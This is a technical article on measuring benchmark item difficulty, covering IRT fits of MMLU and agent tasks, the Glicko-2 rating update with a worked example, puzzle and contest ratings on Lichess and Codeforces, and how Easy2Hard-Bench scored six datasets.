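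In a better test, they calibrated the questions on 99 early models, from families such as Pythia and Llama 2, and again on 606 newer ones, from families such as Llama 3 and Qwen2. The two sets of difficulties had a correlation of 0.832, where sampling noise alone would have allowed 0.967. After correcting for that noise, the two generations still don't share about a quarter of the variance in difficulty. The groups also differ in ability and possibly in how often they had seen MMLU questions in training, so the gap can't be attributed to family alone. The redundancy may well be harmless for someone studying models like those in the pool. But adding more relatives of the old models would make the scores look more certain without making them apply any better to a new generation.

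### What makes MMLU questions hard for the pool

Paquin and Jain also looked for properties of the text that predict difficulty. They measured nine features of each question, including the depth of the reasoning it requires, the complexity of its sentences and the density of named entities such as people and places. Together, these features explained only 3.3% of the variance in difficulty among questions held out from the fit. They explained 7.3% in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and 3.6% in other subjects.

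Eight features of the answer options predicted more, 6.8% of the variance. Questions tended to be harder when the most tempting wrong answer closely resembled the right one. A question's subject alone predicted 13.5%, slightly more than a language-encoding model that read the whole question and its options. Paquin and Jain conclude that no method could recover most of the difficulty from the text. That goes further than their evidence, which comes from one small encoder. A stronger model might find patterns it missed.

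Some of the estimated difficulty comes from mistakes in the benchmark. Other researchers had rechecked 5,984 of the questions and found errors in 374. The faulty questions had an average difficulty of 1.86, compared with −0.10 for the rest. A very high difficulty estimate can therefore mean the answer key is wrong.

In their audit, Paquin and Jain mainly argue that MMLU mixes two abilities, factual recall and reasoning, and that its overall score favours recall. In support, they found that the link between text and difficulty differs between STEM and non-STEM subjects. Named entities made STEM questions harder but had no effect elsewhere, and this was the only one of nine such differences to pass their strictest test. Their model with separate STEM and non-STEM abilities also predicted hidden answers better than a model with one ability.

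However, the improvement was tiny. The extra ability multiplied the probability given to each hidden answer by about 1.0003 on average. The two abilities also correlated at 0.965, so a single scale is a close approximation for most models in this pool. It is less accurate for models that specialize in reasoning, such as Qwen2-72B, which was 0.88 standard deviations stronger in STEM than in other subjects.

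Guessing can distort such analyses because the 25% guessing floor makes weak models look insensitive to reasoning depth. Paquin and Jain initially found a correlation of −0.77 between ability and sensitivity to depth, which suggested that deep reasoning questions reduced stronger models' performance much more. When they simulated answers with the floor and no real effect, the correlation was even stronger, at −0.90. After they built the floor into their statistical model, a small effect remained. For each additional unit of ability, a one-standard-deviation increase in depth lowered a model's performance by a further 0.086 logits.

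### Repeated runs of the same model

A researcher who can't find more models can run the same ones again. A language model's answers often vary from run to run, so averaging over many runs measures its chance of success more precisely. But rerunning a model doesn't remove its quirks. For example, a model that memorized a question will keep answering it correctly.

Suppose 12 models have the same ability, but on one item half of them succeed 80% of the time and the other half 20%. A single answer from a randomly chosen model has a variance of 0.25. Of this, 0.16 comes from variation between runs of the same model and 0.09 from differences between models. Averaging over repeated runs of each model reduces only the 0.16.

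| Design | Total answers | Standard error of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 models, 1 run each | 12 | 0.58 |
| 12 models, 32 runs each | 384 | 0.36 |
| 12 models, unlimited runs | unlimited | 0.35 |
| 32 models, 1 run each | 32 | 0.35 |

In this example, 32 answers from different models estimate difficulty as precisely as 384 answers from 12 models. Treating the 384 answers as independent would give a standard error of 0.10, less than a third of the true figure. The standard errors here are for difficulty across models in general. If we only wanted to estimate difficulty for these 12 models, enough runs would remove nearly all of the uncertainty.

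### Using answer probabilities

Some models provide the probability they assign to each option in a multiple-choice question, so they don't need to be run repeatedly. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 60%, recording 0.6 instead of just marking the answer right shows how close the decision was.

Takayama and Shimizu developed a way to combine such probabilities with ordinary right-or-wrong answers in one 2PL fit, known as fractional-response IRT. Each cell of the response matrix holds a value q between 0 and 1, and contributes this amount to the quantity that the fit maximizes:

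q × log P + (1 − q) × log(1 − P)

When q is 0 or 1, this is the usual log-likelihood. For values in between, it isn't the logarithm of a true probability, but it still gives sensible estimates as long as q equals P on average. Using a probability for q helps because it varies less than a right-or-wrong answer with the same average.

To measure the benefit, they simulated pools of up to 1,100 testers, usually on 100 items. In every format, the error in the item parameters fell in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of testers. Using probabilities lowered the error at any given N but didn't change this rate. When a pool had 100 testers with right-or-wrong answers, adding 50 with probabilities worked slightly better than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong answers. But adding a few right-or-wrong testers to 100 testers with probabilities made the estimates worse, because the method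 weights noisy and precise answers equally.

These gains are probably optimistic. In the simulation, when a model has a 50% chance of answering an item correctly, its probability response has a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.5 for a right-or-wrong answer. Takayama and Shimizu based the 0.11 partly on how much a model's probabilities change when it answers the same question again. Differences between equally able models are a separate source of variation and could be larger. In the 12-model example, exact probabilities would reduce the standard error from 0.58 to no less than 0.35 logits, the same limit as with unlimited runs.

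Takayama and Shimizu then applied the method to MMLU, combining the Open LLM Leaderboard's probabilities with HELM's right-or-wrong answers. Of the 6,544 models, only 22 appeared in both sources, and these tended to get higher ability estimates from the HELM data. Much of the difference seems to come from the scoring. A model that always gives the correct option a probability of 60% averages 0.6 on the Open LLM Leaderboard and 1 on HELM. The two sources agreed much better when the researchers counted each model's most probable option as its answer. The method's central assumption, that both formats have the same average, therefore doesn't hold for these data.

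A large pool also didn't guarantee a difficulty score for every question. For 3,697 of MMLU's 14,042 questions, the estimated discrimination was zero. These questions have no difficulty score because their curves are flat, with no particular point at which the chance of success reaches 50%. The problem affected 121 of 270 questions in high school mathematics but only 5 of 193 in high school government and politics. One plausible reason is that the models had to answer the maths questions without working them out. Paquin and Jain's fit gives all 14,042 questions a difficulty, but the value depends heavily on the prior for any question with a nearly flat curve.

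The approach may also be of limited use for newer models. Some developers don't reveal probabilities, and a model that reasons before answering has no single answer probability to record at the start.

### When the fitting method fails

The standard errors above assume that the software finds the right estimates for the data it has. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*. Most IRT software was designed for human exams, whereas AI benchmarks often have few models, thousands of items and abilities that are skewed or clustered.

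Jiang and colleagues simulated response matrices under three IRT models, using realistic item parameters and ability distributions from six language-model benchmarks, so they knew the true values. They compared marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference and a neural method of the same type as PSN-IRT across 18,000 simulated conditions. The classical methods could become too slow or demanding for large benchmarks. The methods that scaled well could give unreliable item parameters and model rankings when the pool was small or the models' abilities were not normally distributed.

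This is a practical problem because researchers often choose fast methods for benchmarks with many items. These results make Zhou and colleagues' neural fit especially doubtful, since it used only 12 models. Paquin and Jain used variational inference with 1,000 models, which is a safer number, but the abilities of leaderboard models may not be normally distributed. The choice of IRT model also matters. When Paquin and Jain replaced the 2PL with the 1PL, the new difficulties correlated with the old ones at 0.894, a much bigger change than they found between random halves of their pool.

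*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports bunched scores on one safety benchmark, Anthropic Red Team, where 67 of 77 models had safety scores above 0.95. The fitted abilities of these 67 models still ranged from 1.19 to 6.06, which the study presents as an advantage of IRT over raw scores. But answers that are nearly all the same contain little information about the items, and a more careful fitting method can't make up for that. By the standard-error formula, 77 models with a 95% chance of success give about as much information as 15 models with a 50% chance.

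### Predicting difficulty before anyone has answered

Krsteski and Meyer tried to predict a task's difficulty score from its description, for tasks that have no responses yet. They first fitted a 1PL model to the results of their 497 agents and then trained a separate model to predict the fitted difficulties. They standardized difficulty within each benchmark so that the predictor couldn't score well just by identifying which benchmarks are hard.

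To predict difficulty without running an agent on the tasks, Krsteski and Meyer had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write out its reasoning about each task from the description alone. They then fed this reasoning to five smaller models and recorded how uncertain each model's prediction of the next token was at every point, a quantity called *entropy*. They combined summaries of this uncertainty with features such as text length and numerical representations of the text's meaning. They estimate that this takes about 4 million tokens for 100 tasks, a twenty-fifth of what ten real attempts per task would use.

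They tested the predictions on tasks from benchmarks used to train the predictor and on tasks from new benchmarks. The figures are rank correlations between the predictions and the fitted difficulties.

| Features used | New tasks from known benchmarks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Text length only | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Numerical representation of meaning | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy from one model | 0.193 | 0.137 |
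| All features | 0.399 | 0.225 |

The full set of features clearly beats text length, but the predictions are weak. In a related test, the same kind of predictor correctly ordered 68% of task pairs from known benchmarks and 60% from unseen ones, compared with 50% for guessing. A benchmark designer could use the predictions to pick out tasks that are likely to be hard, but not to give an individual task a reliable score. Even a perfect predictor would only reproduce the difficulty for this pool of agents.

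Krsteski and Meyer also show that AUC, a common accuracy measure, can make bad predictions look good. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. The fitted difficulties score 0.937. Giving every task the same difficulty still scores 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often and so ability alone separates many successes from failures. Giving each task its benchmark's average difficulty scores 0.806, although this can't distinguish between tasks within the same benchmark. An earlier study of coding agents had used AUC to judge its difficulty predictions.

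They also suggest comparing the predictions with real results once these are available. A task much harder than predicted may be faulty, and one much easier may have appeared in the models' training data. They illustrate this with two tasks from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had examined. One lacked necessary information and was 1.41 standard deviations harder than predicted. The other showed signs of having been in training data and was 0.56 standard deviations easier. But both tasks had the same predicted difficulty, 0.05, which is close to the benchmark's average, so their observed difficulties alone would have pointed to the same conclusions.

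## How Glicko-2 rates a problem as if it were an opponent

IRT usually starts from a finished response matrix. Puzzle websites never have one, because new problems and attempts keep arriving and people improve with practice. Some of these sites instead use a method from competitive chess. They treat each attempt as a game between a problem and a tester, called a solver. The solver wins by solving the problem and loses otherwise. A rating system then adjusts both ratings, and the problem's rating is its difficulty score.

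### Elo's formula is the 1PL curve

Arpad Elo's chess system starts from the *expected score*, the average number of points a player should get from a game, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. (A draw counts as half a point, but puzzles have no draws.) For a player with rating R and an opponent with rating Rⱼ, it is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R − Rⱼ)/400))

A lead of 200 points gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or 76%. Lecture notes from the University at Buffalo call the system's main property additive invariance: only the difference between the ratings matters. The 1PL has the same property, and the two curves are identical once rating differences are converted into logits. Since 10 is e^2.3026, 10^(D/400) equals e^(D/173.7178), so dividing a rating difference D by 173.7178 gives its value in logits. A 200-point lead is 1.15 logits, for which the 1PL also gives 76%.

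After a game, Elo's system adds K × (S − E) to each player's rating, where S is the player's actual score, E is the expected score and K is a constant. Suppose K is 40 and a solver rated 1700 fails a puzzle rated 1500. The puzzle's expected score was 0.24 and its actual score is 1, so it gains 40 × 0.76, or about 30 points, and the solver loses the same amount.

With a fixed K, the puzzle gains those 30 points whether it has had two attempts or 20,000. Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, considers this the fundamental weakness of Elo's system, which treats every rating as equally precise. For each player, Glicko-2 also keeps a *rating deviation* (RD), which is the standard error of the rating, and a *volatility* (σ), which measures how much the player's true strength is likely to fluctuate. A new player or puzzle typically starts with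 a rating of 1500, an RD of 350 and a volatility of 0.06.

### One update, step by step

Glicko-2 groups games into *rating periods* and treats those in each period as simultaneous. Glickman illustrates the calculation with a player who meets three opponents in one period. Here the player is replaced by a puzzle with a rating of 1500, an RD of 200 and a volatility of 0.06. A solver rated 1400 fails the puzzle, and solvers rated 1550 and 1700 solve it, so the puzzle wins one game and loses two.

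**Rescaling.** The algorithm converts ratings and RDs into logits:

μ = (rating − 1500) / 173.7178  φ = RD / 173.7178

The puzzle gets μ = 0 and φ = 1.151. The three solvers get μ values of −0.576, 0.288 and 1.151.

**Discounting uncertain opponents.** A result against a solver of unknown strength says less about the puzzle. The function g reduces its influence:

g(φⱼ) = 1 / √(1 + 3φⱼ²/π²)

It equals 1 for a solver whose rating is certain and falls as the solver's RD grows.

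**Expected score.** The puzzle's expected score against each solver is the logistic curve with g as its slope:

Eⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−g(φⱼ)(μ − μⱼ)))

Elo's formula would give the puzzle a 24% chance of beating the 1700 solver. Glicko-2 gives it 30%, because the solver's RD is 300, so their true strength could be well below 1700.

| Solver's rating | Solver's RD | Result | g | Puzzle's expected score | Effect on puzzle's rating |
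|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1400 | 30 | fails | 0.995 | 64% | +47 |
| 1550 | 100 | solves | 0.953 | 43% | −54 |
| 1700 | 300 | solves | 0.724 | 30% | −29 |

The last column comes from the final step of the algorithm.

**What the games alone suggest.** Two quantities summarize the period:

v = 1 / Σ g(φⱼ)² Eⱼ(1 − Eⱼ)  Δ = v × Σ g(φⱼ)(sⱼ − Eⱼ)

Here sⱼ is 1 if the puzzle won and 0 if it lost. Δ is the estimated change from the old rating, based only on the game results, and v is the variance of that estimate. In the example, Δ is −0.48 logits, or −84 points, and v is 1.78, which gives a standard error of 232 points.

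**New volatility.** The algorithm finds the value of x that solves this equation, and then sets the new volatility σ′ to e^(x/2):

e^x (Δ² − φ² − v − e^x) / (2(φ² + v + e^x)²) − (x − ln σ²) / τ² = 0

The first term raises the volatility when the size of the surprise, Δ², is larger than uncertainty about the rating and luck in the games would explain. The other term pulls the volatility back towards its old value, with a strength set by the constant τ. Glickman recommends a τ between 0.3 and 1.2, or as low as 0.2 where extremely improbable results are likely, according to comments reproduced in gno.land's *glicko2.gno*, a program that implements the system.

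There is no formula for x, so software searches for it numerically. According to his website, *Glicko Ratings*, Glickman corrected an unstable version of this search in February 2012. Older software may still use the unstable version. In the example, τ is 0.5, Δ² is 0.23, and φ² + v is 3.10. The results were unsurprising, so the volatility falls slightly, to 0.059996.

**New RD.** The algorithm widens the old uncertainty to allow for possible change since the last period, and then narrows it using the new games:

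φ* = √(φ² + σ′²)  φ′ = 1 / √(1/φ*² + 1/v)

The puzzle's RD rises from 200 to 200.3 and then drops to 151.5.

**New rating.** Finally, the rating moves by the total surprise, scaled by the new uncertainty:

μ′ = μ + φ′² × Σ g(φⱼ)(sⱼ − Eⱼ)

The puzzle's new rating is 1464. The rating moved 36 of the 84 points implied by the games alone, because the old rating also counts as evidence. *skillratings*, a free software library documented on Docs.rs, includes Glickman's example as a test and gets the same results.

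The solvers' ratings change too, with the puzzle as their opponent. These changes can be large at first. If a new solver beats a new puzzle, the library raises the solver's rating from 1500 to 1662, lowers the puzzle's from 1500 to 1338, and reduces both RDs from 350 to 290.

Glickman, quoted in HexDocs' *Exglicko2*, advises an average of at least 10 to 15 games per player in each period. Many website operators would rather update a rating immediately. The choice of period hardly matters for one puzzle and a few attempts. If each of the three attempts is its own period, the puzzle ends at 1463.8, or at 1464.2 with the attempts in reverse order. The effect is much larger over thousands of attempts, because each new period adds volatility.

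### Chess puzzles on Lichess

Lichess, a free chess website, makes its puzzles from real games, using software to find interesting positions and a chess engine to check them. Its *new puzzles are here* explains that puzzles use the same Glicko-2 system as games between people, and adds that the ratings of new puzzles may be inaccurate.

Unplayed puzzles start at 1500, which produces a tall spike in the distribution of ratings. A puzzle rated 1500 may therefore be of medium difficulty or may never have been tried, and only its RD distinguishes the two cases. Lichess's *some puzzling analysis* also reports smaller spikes below 1500, probably from puzzles with only a few attempts. It suggests that there are no such spikes above 1500 because more solvers have ratings in that range, so harder puzzles collect attempts faster.

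Lichess departs from Glickman's description by rating games one at a time, without a rating period, according to *Lichess ratings are not Glicko-2*, a personal post on the site's blog.

### Programming problems on Codeforces

Codeforces, which runs programming contests, rates its contestants and problems on the same Elo-like scale. According to Codeforces, a contestant in a typical contest has about a 50% chance of solving a problem with the same rating as their own, a 75% chance if the problem is rated 200 points lower, and a 90% chance if it is rated 400 points lower. These are rounded values from Elo's formula. The announcement didn't explain how Codeforces calculates the ratings, so it is unclear how closely the method resembles an ordinary 1PL fit.

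A problem's rating is more useful than the number of people who solved it. Chenmark (2016), in *Rating the Difficulty of Codeforces Problems*, notes that this number also depends on how recent the contest was and on its date and time.

Codeforces rates problems using only results from during the contest, so time pressure is part of the difficulty. One user complained about a problem rated 3700 that about 130 people had solved. Another replied that nobody had solved it during the contest, probably because it came after six other problems and time ran out. Counting later solutions would have a different drawback, since by then people can copy the published answer.

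Extreme ratings are especially doubtful. After Mike Mirzayanov, who founded Codeforces, revised the formulas in 2020, a problem that nobody had solved briefly received a rating of −1. As with the 1PL, a problem that nobody has solved has no finite difficulty estimate unless something other than the results limits it. Mirzayanov fixed the error and restricted all ratings to between 800 and 3500, saying he didn't consider them reliable for very easy or very hard problems.

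### How Glicko-2 differs from an IRT fit

A Glicko-2 update is close to a Bayesian 1PL fit that uses the old rating as the prior. With zero volatility, no uncertainty in the solvers' ratings and a very wide prior, the new RD becomes 1 / √ΣE(1 − E) logits, which is the standard error the 1PL gives for an item's difficulty. The two methods differ mainly in how they handle time.

An ordinary IRT fit gives each tester one ability for the whole dataset. Glicko-2 uses the solver's rating at the time of each attempt, so a person who fails a puzzle as a beginner and solves a similar one two years later doesn't look inconsistent. *Easy2Hard-Bench* used IRT where it was reasonable to treat ability as constant and Glicko-2 where the records showed solvers changing over time. Glicko-2 also needs only the current ratings of the solver and the problem to process an attempt, while an IRT fit would normally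 have to use the whole matrix of results again.

The drawback of this speed is that Glicko-2 doesn't revise earlier updates when later results give a better estimate of a solver's rating. Suppose a strong programmer joins a site, solves a very hard problem while their rating is still low, and then rises quickly. The problem's rating has already dropped too far, and only further attempts can correct it. The function g limits this error if the solver's RD was high, but not if it was low. A joint IRT fit would use the programmer's later results as well when estimating the problem's difficulty. A Codeforces user suspects a similar error in that site's ratings. One problem is rated only 2700 even though just three strong programmers solved it, perhaps because one of them was rated about 2000, far below their real level.

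Tracking change has little advantage for language models, because a saved version of a model doesn't improve between questions. Researchers can also usually wait until they have all the answers. In that case, a joint fit makes better use of the data, and its result doesn't depend on an arbitrary order of "games".

Glicko-2 also has no guessing parameter. If a multiple-choice question with four options is far too hard for everyone who attempts it, they all guess, and 25% are right. On Elo's curve, a 25% chance of success corresponds to a problem rated 191 points above the solver. The question's rating therefore settles near 1591 if the solvers are rated near 1400, but near 1991 if they are rated near 1800. This affects chess puzzles and programming problems less, because a random move or program rarely works.

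The other missing parameter is discrimination, the steepness of a problem's curve. Suppose solvers rated 1600 have a 50% chance of solving a problem, but its curve is half as steep as Elo's. Solvers at 1400 succeed 36% of the time, which corresponds to a difficulty of 1500 on Elo's curve. Solvers at 1800 succeed 64% of the time, which corresponds to 1700. The same problem is therefore rated 200 points higher if the stronger group attempts it than if the weaker group does. Greateric, a Codeforces user, proposed an index that compares the steepness of a problem's curve with that of the ideal Elo curve. An index of 1 means the results match Elo's predictions, and 0 means solvers succeed half the time whatever their rating.

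### Volatility when the problem doesn't change

Glickman designed volatility for players whose skill can change suddenly. *Dynamic paired comparison models with stochastic variances* (Glickman, 2001) presents the statistical model behind it and gives the development of human cognitive ability as an example. A chess position doesn't change, however, and if a puzzle's difficulty is also constant, an attempt from three years ago is as informative as one from this morning.

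Volatility makes the system give older attempts less weight. Each period adds σ² to the puzzle's uncertainty, and eventually this offsets the reduction from new attempts. With a volatility of 0.06, one attempt per period and well-rated solvers who succeed half the time, the RD stops falling at about 60 points. The latest 23 attempts then carry about half the weight in the rating. With 15 attempts per period, the RD levels off at about 30 points, and the latest 90 attempts carry half the weight. The algorithm can lower a stable puzzle's volatility, but the worked example shows that it does so very slowly.

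The published Lichess ratings show a similar floor. For three puzzles from the Hugging Face dataset and its dataset card, the next table compares the RD with the standard error that a fixed difficulty would have after the same number of attempts. The standard errors assume precisely rated solvers with a 50% chance of success.

| Attempts | Published RD | Standard error for a fixed difficulty |
|---|---|---|
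| 569 | 74 | 15 |
| 7,530 | 75 | 4 |
| 30,875 | 74 | 2 |

Having more than fifty times as many attempts made no difference to the RD. The lowest RD in the dataset is 45, even though at least one puzzle has more than seven million attempts. Volatility may not be the only cause, because Lichess may also set a minimum RD directly. In either case, the RD no longer measures how much evidence the site has collected.

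A researcher with a fixed set of problems could set the problems' volatility to zero and keep volatility only for the solvers. This assumes that difficulty is constant, but an unchanged problem can become easier for solvers if it becomes famous or its solution appears in a tutorial. The rating scale can also shift. One Codeforces user noted that a rating above 2200 was much more impressive in the early 2010s, so ratings from different years may not be comparable.

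A compiler of chess puzzle books wrote on Lichess about a puzzle with more than 220,000 attempts. It was rated 1515 in data from 2021 and 899 when the compiler checked again. A solver rated 1515 would have a 50% chance of solving it at the old rating and a 97% chance at the new one. A day after the compiler's newsletter came out, the rating had risen to 1264. The position had not changed, and swings of several hundred points are far larger than expected with an RD of about 75. One possible cause is that people can practise a single theme, such as checkmate in two moves. Knowing the theme gives away part of the answer, so the puzzle is easier for them than for people who see it without a hint.

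### When solvers choose what to attempt

A rating system needs a rule for people who saw a problem but didn't attempt it. Codeforces faced this issue in its Division 3 contests, which are meant for weaker programmers. Strong programmers may enter unofficially, but many skipped the hardest problems. Mirzayanov explained that the old formulas treated a skipped problem as a failure by a highly rated contestant, which raised the problem's rating. Tem_shett (2020), in *Setting problem difficulties*, cited a Division 3 contest whose last problem was rated 2600, which implies that a contestant with that rating would have a 50% chance of solving it.

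The error can be large. Suppose that 100 contestants with ratings of 1600 attempt a problem and 50 solve it, so its difficulty is 1600. Ten contestants with ratings of 2400 could almost certainly solve it but don't try. If a 1PL fit counts them as failures, the estimated difficulty rises to about 1670. With 100 such contestants instead of ten, it rises to about 2400.

Leaving out contestants who skip a problem can cause the opposite error. Suppose again that 50 of the 100 contestants at 1600 can solve the problem, but 30 of the others recognize that they can't and move on. Of the 70 who try, 50 (71%) succeed. The estimated difficulty drops to about 1440 because the 30 who skipped the problem aren't counted as failures. Mirzayanov also didn't want to count only the official contestants, since including unofficial ones sometimes gives a more accurate rating for a hard problem. He changed the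 formulas but didn't expect the new ratings to be perfect.

People can also skip a problem without judging its difficulty. A Codeforces user described a team contest in which a problem that the user thought deserved a rating of about 1500 received 2500 because "everyone was too lazy to read a long statement". Weaker teams often watch the scoreboard and attempt whatever the strong teams have already solved, so an easy problem that nobody opens early can stay unsolved for hours. Another user objected that realizing a problem is easy is part of solving it. This objection is reasonable if the rating should predict contest results, but less so if it should predict what happens when a person or a model has to attempt the problem.

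Some sites choose the problems for the solver. According to PlayStrategy's *Puzzle FAQ*, the site groups puzzles by rating and gives people puzzles from the group that best matches their own rating. This makes the share of successful attempts useless as a measure of difficulty, because people at every level solve about half of the puzzles they get. But it doesn't necessarily bias the ratings, because the choice depends on the solver's rating, which the rating formula already takes into account. Matching also produces the most informative attempts, since the outcome is least predictable when the solver and the puzzle have equal ratings.

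It even helps when a problem's curve is flat. Suppose the earlier problem, with a true 50% point of 1600 and half the usual steepness, is rated 1500. Solvers at 1500 succeed only 43% of the time, so its rating rises, and the site matches it with stronger solvers until the rating reaches 1600. The rating is then right for solvers near that level, but the site has little evidence about anyone else. Elo's curve gives a solver at 2400 a 99% chance of success, while the true figure is 91%.

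Researchers avoid most of these selection effects when they run every model on every item. The effects can still bias difficulty scores taken from contest or puzzle records, even if researchers recalculate the scores with a better formula, because the records often don't show why an attempt is missing.

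## Easy2Hard-Bench: both methods applied to six datasets

*Easy2Hard-Bench*, which Mucong Ding and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, gives difficulty scores to 92,159 questions in six datasets. Few earlier benchmarks labelled their questions by difficulty, and those that did were usually coarse, such as MATH with its five levels. Ding and colleagues wanted a continuous score for each question, with an estimate of its uncertainty. They used human results for three new datasets and language models' results for three existing benchmarks.

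| Dataset | Items | Raw data | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC (school maths contests) | 3,975 | Percentage of entrants who solved each problem | IRT |
| Codeforces (programming) | 7,663 | Submissions and contestants' ratings over time | Glicko-2 |
| Lichess (chess puzzles) | 76,763 | Lichess's own puzzle and player ratings | Glicko-2 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 1,319 | Models' right and wrong answers | IRT |
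| ARC (school science) | 1,172 | Models' right and wrong answers | IRT |
| Winogrande (common sense) | 1,267 | Models' right and wrong answers | IRT |

### Maths scores from published percentages

The AMC dataset combines several American contests. The AMC 8, 10 and 12 are multiple-choice papers for school students of different ages. The AIME is harder, and students enter it by invitation. HMMT, the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, has November and February editions, and the February one reaches olympiad level.

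For each problem, Ding and colleagues collected the percentage of entrants who solved it, or calculated it from published results. Some of these percentages are very precise. In a 2019 AMC 8 report reproduced in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, 80.53% of 94,687 students answered the first question correctly, with a standard error of about 0.13 percentage points.

But a percentage doesn't show which students solved which problems. With individual answers, students who sat two contests would link them on one scale. Without such links, comparing contests requires an assumption about who entered. Suppose that everyone in a contest has the same ability θ and nobody guesses. If a share p of them solve a problem, the 1PL gives its difficulty as:

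b = θ − ln(p / (1 − p))

Two problems in the same contest have the same θ, so the one with the lower percentage is harder. For problems in different contests, the comparison also depends on the difference in θ between the two groups of entrants, which can't be calculated from the percentages.

Ding and colleagues assumed that entrants at a given level are equally able every year. To compare the levels, they used ratings from Art of Problem Solving, an online community for contest maths that rates the difficulty of whole competitions from 1 to 10. The AMC difficulty scores therefore depend partly on expert opinion as well as on students' results.

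A few problems from the released dataset show how much the choice of contest matters.

| Contest | Solved by | Score | Solved by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 10 | 63% | 0.194 | 5% | 0.289 |
| AIME | 84% | 0.497 | 16% | 0.600 |
| HMMT February | 43% | 0.722 | 6% | 0.813 |

The score rises by about 0.1 from an easy problem to a hard one within a contest. It rises by 0.2 from the hard AMC 10 problem to the easy AIME problem, although 5% of AMC 10 entrants solved the first and 84% of AIME entrants solved the second. The order may well be right, since AIME entrants are a selected group. But under the formula above, the AIME problem is harder only if AIME entrants are more than 4.6 logits stronger than AMC 10 entrants, and the percentages don't show whether they are.

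The same assumption largely determines the scores of problems that nobody solved. One such problem from HMMT November has a score of 0.663, and two from HMMT February have scores of 0.925 and 0.945. All three have the same solve rate, so the differences must come from the contest level and the prior.

To check the scores, Ding and colleagues compared them with the Art of Problem Solving ratings for four problems from different contests and found the same order. This is weak support, because those ratings were already the reference standard for the scores.

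Po-Shen Loh's *AMC & AIME Problems by Difficulty* rates problems with an Elo-like system, using people's attempts on a single practice platform rather than percentages from separate groups. Anyone who attempts problems from several contests there helps to link those contests.

The AMC students and the language models also face slightly different tasks. Ding and colleagues removed the five answer options from the AMC problems, so a model has to produce an answer instead of choosing one as the students did. A problem that students solved by eliminating options may be harder for a model than its difficulty score suggests.

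The separation between contests also affects later work with these scores. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict a quantity from a model's internal activity. Their probes predicted the AMC scores with a correlation of about 0.88. Some of that accuracy could come from recognizing a contest's style, since knowing the contest narrows the score considerably.

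### Programming and chess

For Codeforces, Ding and colleagues downloaded submission records and each contestant's rating history, then calculated the problems' ratings from them with Glicko-2. They used the official Codeforces problem ratings only as a check. The dataset includes only problems with an accepted Python solution and at least one complete test case.

A contestant who reads a problem and gives up leaves no submission. If the calculation omits these contestants, it has the selection problem described in the previous section, and hard problems will look easier than they are.

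For Lichess, Easy2Hard-Bench rescaled the site's existing puzzle ratings instead of running a new calculation, so the large swings and the floor on the rating deviation that affect Lichess ratings also affect its scores. It kept only puzzles with a one-move answer and resampled them to balance the types of puzzle.

Easy2Hard-Bench treats further human checks as unnecessary for the AMC, Codeforces and Lichess scores, because these came from real competitions and established rating systems. That is a good reason to believe the scores describe human performance, but it doesn't remove the problems of missing attempts and of comparing different groups of entrants.

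### Three benchmarks scored by language models

GSM8K, ARC and Winogrande had no accessible records of human performance, so Ding and colleagues used the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had the results of more than 5,000 models on each question. A Winogrande question asks which of two people or things fills the blank in a sentence, as in "The TV that Samantha bought costs more than that of Carrie, because _ was rich."

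Easy2Hard-Bench tried the 1PL, 2PL, 3PL and 4PL and chose the 1PL, adding a guessing parameter for multiple-choice questions. The paper argues that all the questions are solvable, so no ceiling parameter is needed, and assumes that questions within a dataset discriminate equally well. For GSM8K, which has no answer options, this method ranks the questions by failure rate if every model attempted every question.

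The choice of models therefore matters a great deal. For each dataset, Ding and colleagues ran a greedy search for a subset of the leaderboard's models whose average accuracy ranked the questions as closely as possible to human judgements. A greedy search builds a solution in steps, taking whichever step helps most at the time. The human judgements came from the same survey they used to check the finished scores.

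### Why the scores do not compare across datasets

Ding and colleagues rescaled all the difficulties to run from 0 to 1 within each dataset. This gives the six datasets a common format, but it doesn't put them on a common scale. Here are two problems with similar scores:

- **GSM8K, 0.756:** Lee's sheep and geese have 70 legs and 20 heads in total. How many sheep are there?
- **AMC, 0.784:** Each row and column of a 16 × 16 table contains at most 4 distinct integers. What is the largest possible number of distinct integers in the whole table?

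The first is a school exercise and the second comes from HMMT February. Their scores are so close because each is harder than about 89% of the problems in its own dataset.

Rescaling subtracts a starting value and divides by a range, and both differ between datasets. If difficulties run from −3 to 3 logits in one dataset and from 0 to 8 in another, a score of 0.5 means 0 logits in the first and 4 in the second. A rise of 0.1 means 0.6 logits in the first and 0.8 in the second. The range can also depend on a few extreme items, so adding one very hard problem could lower the scores of all the others.

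Undoing the rescaling would not make difficulty scores comparable across datasets. The students in the AMC data and the models in the GSM8K data answered none of the same questions, so nothing links their two scales. AMC's higher average score (0.437, against 0.307 for Lichess) doesn't mean that the maths problems are harder than the chess puzzles.

### The human check

To check the scores that came from language models, Ding and colleagues surveyed 50 undergraduate and graduate students. Each of the ten questionnaires had ten pairs of questions from each of GSM8K, ARC and Winogrande, for a total of 100 pairs per dataset. Five students answered each questionnaire, so each pair received five votes.

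The students chose which question in each pair would be harder for an average high school graduate. They didn't have to solve either question, and the instructions encouraged them to use their intuition when unsure. The survey therefore measured how hard a question looks, which may differ from how often people get it wrong. The instructions also described what makes a question hard, such as complex computations in GSM8K. Students who followed this advice would tend to choose the problem with more steps, and models also fail more often on GSM8K problems with more steps.

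Ding and colleagues compared the majority vote on each pair with the order of the difficulty scores.

| Dataset | Agreement with the majority | Average discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.942 | 0.026 |
| ARC | 0.737 | 0.096 |
| Winogrande | 0.734 | 0.113 |

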